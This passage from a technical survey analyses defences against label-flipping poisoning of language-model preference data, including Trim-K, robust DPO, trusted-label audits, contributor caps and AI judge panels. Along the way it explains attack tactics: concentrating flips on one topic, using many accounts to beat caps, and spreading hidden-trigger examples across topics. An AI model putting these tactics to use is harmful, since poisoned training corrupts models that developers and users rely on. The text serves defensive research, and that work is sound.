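| Mandal and colleagues | Any share η of whole comparisons | Target policy | η^(1/4) | 3-fold |
| Mandal and colleagues | Any share η of whole comparisons | Target policy and its average features | √η | 10-fold |
| Zhou and colleagues | Any share η of labels | Every direction | η | 100-fold |
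| Zhou and colleagues | Any share η of labels | Target policy | √η | 10-fold |
| Weng and colleagues | Labels picked by chance | Target policy | η | 100-fold |

### Removing the comparisons that could matter most

Trim-K Robust-DPO, introduced by Yang and colleagues, scores each comparison before training starts. The score is β times the distance between the two answers' features, which is the size of the gradient shift that flipping the comparison would cause. Flipping leaves the score unchanged, so the attacker can't disguise it. The method then deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest, which doesn't require guessing which comparisons the attacker changed.

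For N comparisons and at most K flips, the gradient differs from that of DPO on the full clean data by at most

(defence bias) + Kδ/(N − K)

where δ is the highest remaining score. The defence bias is the change that deleting K comparisons would cause even if all labels were honest. The other term is the effect of flips that survive the deletion. Yang and colleagues prove that the defence bias is at most (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the deleted scores.

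Suppose N = 100,000, K = 1,000, every deleted comparison has a score of 1.5, and δ is 0.5. Surviving flips can shift the gradient by about 0.005. Without the defence, the attacker could shift it by S/N, or 0.015. But the defence bias may be as high as 0.02, so the guaranteed limit on the total shift is 0.025, which is worse than the 0.015 without the defence. The guarantee is always worse when a developer uses the general limit on the defence bias, because that limit already includes S/N. Trim-K provably helps only if the deleted comparisons are similar enough to the rest to keep the actual bias small, and a developer can't check this without clean labels.

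Turning the gradient bound into a bound on the policy requires further assumptions. The policy must be log-linear, K must be at least the true number of flips, and training must stay within a fixed distance of the reference model. The remaining data must vary in every direction that training uses, which is a form of uniform coverage. Without the limit on distance, the training loss can become almost flat, and a small error in the gradient could push the policy further away at every step.

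Soft-Trim-K, a milder version, gives high-scoring comparisons less weight instead of deleting them. Both versions can include a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which makes the policy harder to shift but adds its own bias.

### Why corrections for random flips fail against chosen ones

Provably robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced in 2024, assumes that each label flips independently with a known probability η. If z is the reward gap in favour of the recorded winner and ℓ(z) is the ordinary loss, the method minimises

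((1 − η)ℓ(z) − ηℓ(−z)) / (1 − 2η)

On average over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. As with privacy noise, the correction subtracts η from the observed share of labels and divides the result by 1 − 2η.

Suppose a dataset has ten topics with 1,000 comparisons each, annotators prefer the refusal 80% of the time on every topic, and η is 10%. The reward model scores each topic separately. Random flips at that rate lower the observed share to about 74%, and the correction recovers the original share, (0.74 − 0.10)/0.80 = 80%.

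An attacker with the same 1,000 flips can reverse every label on one topic, so that only 20% favour the refusal. The correction lowers that share to (0.20 − 0.10)/0.80 = 12.5%, which strengthens the attack. The learned reward gap is −1.39 without the correction and −1.95 with it, while the true gap is +1.39. On the nine untouched topics, the correction raises the share favouring the refusal from 80% to 87.5%, which is too high.

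Zhou and colleagues show that, for log-linear policies, their method produces the same policy as provably robust DPO. Their bound therefore applies to chosen flips too, but the guarantee is weaker because it includes a corruption term that doesn't disappear with more data. For random flips, they prove that the loss falls in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons, which improves on the 1/n^(1/4) rate proved by Chowdhury and colleagues.

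### How the defences performed

In the Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) test described earlier, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels. They also included random and targeted flips and several other methods. The table shows how far each policy diverges from the one DPO trains on clean data, so lower is better. The targeted attack aimed for a policy about as far from the reference model as the clean policy is, but in the opposite direction.

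| Method | Random flips | Flips with the highest scores | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Random-flip correction | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The random-flip correction was the best method against random flips and the worst against both kinds of chosen flips. Trim-K was best against flips with the highest scores, but slightly worse than plain DPO against the targeted attack, because it deleted only 42% of the flipped comparisons. Trim-K with the penalty did much better, mostly because of the penalty. A method designed for changes in the data distribution did better still against the targeted attack, at 0.103.

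The researchers then repeated the targeted attack on three datasets with 6,000 training comparisons each. They measured divergence on two answers per prompt instead of 100, so the figures are not comparable with those above.

| Data | Labels flipped | Plain DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
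| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

Trim-K without the penalty never clearly beat plain DPO in this test. At 5% corruption, which is closer to what an outside contributor might achieve, the penalty did more harm than the attack.

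Choosing K is also difficult. In another test with 20% of the labels flipped, Yang and colleagues selected K by comparing the results with the clean policy, which a real developer wouldn't have. For Trim-K without the penalty, they selected K = 0, which means no trimming, in eight of nine runs.

### How far the guarantees reach for neural reward models

The linear theorems fit one realistic case fairly well, in which a developer freezes a language model and trains only a final layer that scores answers from the model's features. Even then, the true reward must be close to a weighted sum of those features, and the attacker must not have influenced the data used to train the frozen model.

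The guarantees are weak even in this case. With 4,000 features and differences of length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/4,000. If the reward weights have length at most 3, two sets of weights are never more than 6 apart, so a bound above 6 is uninformative. By the estimate η/(gξ), the bound falls below 6 only when the attacker flips fewer than about seven labels in 100,000. For Trim-K in the example with K = 1,000 and the 384 features that Yang and colleagues used, the bound on the policy's divergence would be at least 46. The largest attack in their experiments caused a divergence of 0.289 under plain DPO. These rough calculations ignore some constants, but they suggest that the theorems greatly overstate typical damage.

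If the developer fine-tunes the whole network, the shift caused by a flip changes during training, so a ranking made before training may become outdated. As with Sever, a small gradient error also no longer implies a small error in the weights. Yang and colleagues have begun to test nonlinear policies, but their network has only eight hidden units.

The bounds by Weng and colleagues cover neural networks in principle, but they assume that training finds the best-fitting policy. Their statistical error depends on the logarithm of the number of policies in the class. For a network with 1 billion 16-bit weights, that logarithm is about 11 billion, so the developer would need more than 11 billion comparisons before the bound could be informative. The coverage factor also contains e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards, and this term is about 400 when R = 3.

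Coverage is still useful as a diagnostic. If the attacker can change only labels, a developer can measure coverage without relying on them, by calculating how much the compared answers differ along each direction of a frozen model's features. A few flipped labels could do the most damage in directions with little variation, so additional comparisons would be most valuable there.

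## Trusted data and limits on what each contributor can corrupt

The limits on learning described so far apply when the developer has no more reason to trust one record than another. But developers can often collect some data that attackers cannot reach, and they usually know who supplied each record. Either kind of information can reduce damage that a learner could not otherwise avoid.

### Trusted prompts without labels

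If the learner knows the input distribution, the best guaranteed error under nasty noise falls from 1.5η to η. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* shows that the learner can get this knowledge from a clean sample of unlabelled prompts.

For each candidate rule, the learner estimates what share of the records the attacker must have changed if that rule were correct. Suppose a rule contradicts 1% of the training labels. It agrees with all the labels on one topic, but that topic makes up 3% of the training data and only 2% of the clean prompts. If the rule is correct, the attacker must have planted about 2% of the records, made up of the 1% with wrong labels and the extra 1% on that topic. The learner then looks for a randomised rule that disagrees with each candidate no more often than that candidate's estimate. The estimate for the correct rule is at most about η, so the learner's error is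 also at most about η.

The theorem requires about d/ε⁴ clean prompts, where ε is the error allowed on top of η. For the linear probe with d = 4,001, that is about 40 million prompts at ε = 10% and 400 billion at ε = 1%. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for it either. If the training data and the trusted prompts were meant to have the same mix of topics, a developer can still run a simpler check by comparing how often each topic occurs in the two.

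Live traffic isn't automatically trustworthy, because attackers can send prompts too. Comparing samples from different months or products would expose an attacker who inflated a topic's share of the traffic in only one of them.

### Trusted labels when most of the data are false

If half of the data are corrupt, an attacker can build a false dataset that looks just like the honest one but supports a different answer, so no learner can tell which answer is right. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies two ways to learn despite this. In list-decodable learning, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which must be accurate. In semi-verified learning, the learner also has a few verified examples, and it can use about log m of them to pick the right answer from a list of m.

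Suppose a list contains one correct classifier and nine that get half of the boundary cases wrong, an overall error of 1% in the running example. A wrong classifier labels k random verified examples correctly with probability 0.99^k, so it takes 677 examples to eliminate all nine with 99% confidence. If the developer verifies only boundary cases, the probability falls to 0.5^k and 10 examples are enough. Doubling the list to 20 classifiers raises that number to 11.

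Even the best answer on the list may be poor. For the average of data with standard deviation σ in every direction, Charikar and colleagues guarantee an error of order σ/√(1 − η), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 2σ if a quarter of the data are honest. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows that a longer list can be much more accurate. For Gaussian data, the number of verified points needed does not grow with the number of coordinates. If a quarter of the data are honest, an error of 0.1σ takes about 19,000 verified points, ignoring constants, compared with about 400,000 using verified data alone for the probe's 4,000 activations. But the algorithm would also need an untrusted dataset far larger than anyone could collect, so this reduction is only theoretical.

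Results for crowds of annotators are closer to practice. *A Data Prism* considers evaluators who each judge a random set of r items. If more than 1/16 of them are honest and make no mistakes, r = 4 is enough to recover nearly all the true labels. The threshold is 1/16 because four yes-or-no items have 16 possible answer patterns. If only 1/16 of the evaluators were honest, the others could make all 16 patterns equally common, and the answers would contain no information. If the honest evaluators err on 10% of items, r rises to 5. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves a PAC guarantee for threshold rules when most workers are adversarial, even if the honest ones err more often on some inputs than on others.

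All of these results depend on verified labels that are correct and that an insider cannot alter. A laboratory could have two people label each verified example independently and store the labels where nobody who handles the training data can edit them.

### How many boundary cases to audit

A developer can also use trusted labels to look for the attack. Suppose an attacker has flipped half of the labels on the running example's 2,000 boundary cases. Ferrao and colleagues' relabelling disagreed with 27.5% of the original labels on hard prompts, so an auditor should expect about that much disagreement in a region without poisoned labels, compared with 50% after the attack.

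The table shows how many records an auditor must check to tell the two situations apart, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the attack. The figures are calculations rather than published results, and they assume 5% honest disagreement on clear cases.

| Audit | Disagreement without attack | Disagreement after attack | Records to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary cases only | 27.5% | 50% | 48 |
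| Random records, with boundary cases counted separately | 27.5% | 50% | 2,400 |
| Random records, with one overall rate | 5.45% | 5.90% | 29,000 |

A random audit of 500 records would contain about ten boundary cases. Five of them would look mislabeled instead of the usual two or three, and the auditor would probably attribute the difference to chance.

Auditing the boundary region as a whole can also miss an attack on a single topic. If the region has 20 topics, a sample of 48 includes only two or three cases from each on average. Checking 48 cases per topic takes 960 labels, and with a 5% false-alarm rate, about one clean topic in 20 will look suspicious. The developer has to find the boundary cases with a model that was not trained on the suspect data. Otherwise, the attack may have trained the model to treat these cases as clear.

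### What knowing the source of each record adds

Under Kearns and Li's limit, more data cannot remove the error caused by a fixed share of corrupt records. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that more data can remove this error if the records come from separate known contributors, fewer than half of whom are corrupt. Here η is the share of corrupt contributors, and m is the number of records each contributor supplies.

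Their learner compares every pair of contributors. The distance between two contributors is the largest difference between any rule's error on one dataset and its error on the other, over all rules in the class. The learner keeps each contributor who is close to at least half of the others, then runs ERM on all the data from those it keeps. With enough records, honest contributors are close to one another and pass. A corrupt contributor who passes must be close to at least one honest contributor, so its data can do little harm. The learner doesn't need to be given η or any trusted data.

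With k honest contributors, the excess error is of order

1/√(km) + η/√m

Suppose ten contractors supply 10,000 records each and one contractor is corrupt. Ignoring constants, the formula gives an error of about 0.4%, or 0.04% if each supplies a million records. In a pooled dataset with 10% malicious noise, no deterministic rule can guarantee an error below 11%, however much data there is. An honest contractor that trained only on its own 10,000 records would have an error of order 1%, so sharing data helps even when one of the others is malicious.

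Large batches limit how far a corrupt contractor can shift an average without standing out. If half of all honest records are labelled harmful, the share in a batch of 10,000 varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A corrupt contractor who wants to pass as honest can shift its own share by only about that much, which moves the average over all ten contractors by about 0.05 points. Qiao and Valiant (2017) prove in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* that an error of order η/√m is unavoidable when estimating a distribution, even with infinitely many contributors, where η is the fraction who are corrupt and m is the batch size.

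Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that merging the datasets before training brings back an error of order η/(1 − η), even though the attacker is still confined to a fixed set of contributors. The improvement therefore depends on using the record of who supplied what. Recruiting more contributors cannot replace collecting larger batches, because the error can stay at order η/m. For example, a prompt may be so rare that only a share η of honest contributors have it, once each. Every corrupt contributor can then include it once with the wrong label, creating a tie that comparing contributors cannot resolve.

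Complex rules require very large batches. The 0.4% estimate is about √d times higher for a class with VC dimension d. For the probe, that is 63 times higher, which makes the estimate useless at 10,000 records per contractor. In *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, Jain and Orlitsky (2020) remove d from the part of the error caused by the attacker, but their method needs on the order of d/η² contributors, or 400,000 for the probe at η = 10%. The general method is also computationally inefficient, though they give a fast version for rules on a single score.

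Honest contributors must also draw their data from nearly the same distribution. If one contractor handles chemistry and another handles homework questions, the learner may wrongly flag the chemistry contractor as an attacker. A laboratory can assign items at random and have everyone label some of the same items, so that it can compare contributors' labels directly. When contributors write their own prompts, the laboratory can at least compare how often each topic occurs in each contributor's data.

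*Defense via Consensus* (2026) instead assumes that, when a language model is fine-tuned, more sources teach the desired behaviour than teach any single unwanted one. If four sources out of ten teach the desired behaviour and two groups of three promote different products, the assumption holds even though most sources are bad. It fails when only one specialist source covers a topic, because a useful lesson from one source has no more support than a poisoned lesson from another.

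### Caps and attackers with many accounts

An attacker with many accounts counts as many contributors. If these accounts are the majority, the method of Konstantinov and colleagues may accept their data and reject the honest contributors' data. With fewer accounts, the attacker can still target a small topic. If each contractor labels a batch of 10,000 examples and ten are on that topic, mislabelling all ten changes 0.1% of the batch, which is hard to distinguish from chance when whole batches are compared.

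A developer can limit this by capping how much each contributor adds to a region. Suppose 100 contributors each write 1,000 records, and each honest contributor includes one boundary case on each of 20 topics. The next table shows how many of the 100 accounts an attacker must control to tie the labels. These numbers are calculated from label counts, like the earlier tie points.

| Cap on each contributor | Target | Accounts needed if honest labels agree | Accounts needed if 70% of honest labels are right |
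|---|---|---|---|
| None | All boundary cases | 2 | 1 |
| 20 boundary cases | All boundary cases | 50 | 29 |
| 20 boundary cases | One topic | 5 | 2 |
| 1 case per topic | One topic | 50 | 29 |

The third row shows that a cap on the region does not protect the individual topics within it, because the attacker can use the whole allowance on one topic. An attacker who opens new accounts alongside the 100 honest ones needs 100 accounts instead of 50, or 40 instead of 29.

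The cap has to apply to each person rather than each account. To find accounts run by the same person, a laboratory could look for shared payment details, devices or phrasing. It could also count all of a vendor's workers as one contributor if the vendor could direct them. It should count records after augmentation, because otherwise one report could become 50 examples without breaching the cap.

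Caps are a problem where expertise is scarce. If three chemists wrote most of a topic's examples, a cap would discard most of the honest data on it. Caps on known topics also don't stop a hidden trigger, because one contributor with 1,000 records could spread 250 poisoned examples across many topics.

### Contributors with different corruption rates

A developer may trust some suppliers more than others without trusting any completely. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study records that each have their own known probability of corruption. For the average of bounded data, the best achievable squared error is, up to constants, the smallest value over all cut-offs t of

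1/(number of records with a corruption rate of at most t) + t²

The developer can therefore choose the best cut-off and discard everything above it. Suppose 99,000 records have a corruption rate of 5%, and n audited records have a rate close to zero. Using all the records gives about 0.0025, while using only the audited records gives 1/n. Using only the audited records is better once there are more than about 400.

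For the mean of Gaussian data with d coordinates, the 1 in the formula becomes d. With d = 4,000, using the audited records alone would be better only with more than about 350,000 of them, so a developer with fewer should also keep the less reliable data. The formula is less certain here because the proven lower limit on the squared error is smaller by a factor of √d.

The rates only need to be accurate to within a constant factor, so a laboratory could estimate them from past audits, as long as suppliers can't tell which records it will check. The model also assumes that each record is corrupted independently, which fits a supplier with occasional bad records better than one that is entirely honest or entirely corrupt.

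### Panels of AI judges

When AI judges supply the scores for a reward model, the developer can treat each judge as a contributor. Panels usually average their judges' scores, so a single faulty judge can distort the result. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, replace the average with the geometric median of the score vectors, which cover qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. If a share 1 − η of the judges lie within a distance r of the true scores, the geometric median lies within

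r(1 − η)/√(1 − 2η)

With one bad judge out of three, that is 1.15r, whatever scores the bad judge gives. The breakdown point, the smallest share of bad judges that can move the result arbitrarily far, is ⌈N/2⌉/N for N judges, so a panel of three tolerates one bad judge but not two.

Acharya and colleagues tested panels of judges drawn from 13 open-weight models by replacing some of their scores with false ones. When 30% of the scores were random extremes, the geometric median of a three-judge panel had a typical error of 1.18 on HelpSteer 2, where people had rated answers from 0 to 4. Averaging the same judges' scores gave an error of about 1.45. A single judge with 18 times as many parameters as the whole panel had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. When the false scores were all zeros or the reverse of the true ones, the geometric median and the average performed about equally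 well. On clean data, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4%. Its largest advantage, an error of 9 against almost 5,000, came from false scores far outside the permitted scale, which a developer could simply reject.

The experiment corrupted individual scores, so at a rate of 30%, two or more of the three judges failed together on about 22% of answers. A real attacker could write an answer that fools all three, and no method of combining their scores would then help. The judges' scores were also correlated, at 0.49 to 0.71 on average across the three datasets. Averaging three judges with a correlation of 0.49 is only about as good as averaging 1.5 independent ones. Before relying on a panel, a laboratory should measure how often its judges make the same mistake on answers with trusted labels, including answers that red-teamers wrote to deceive them.
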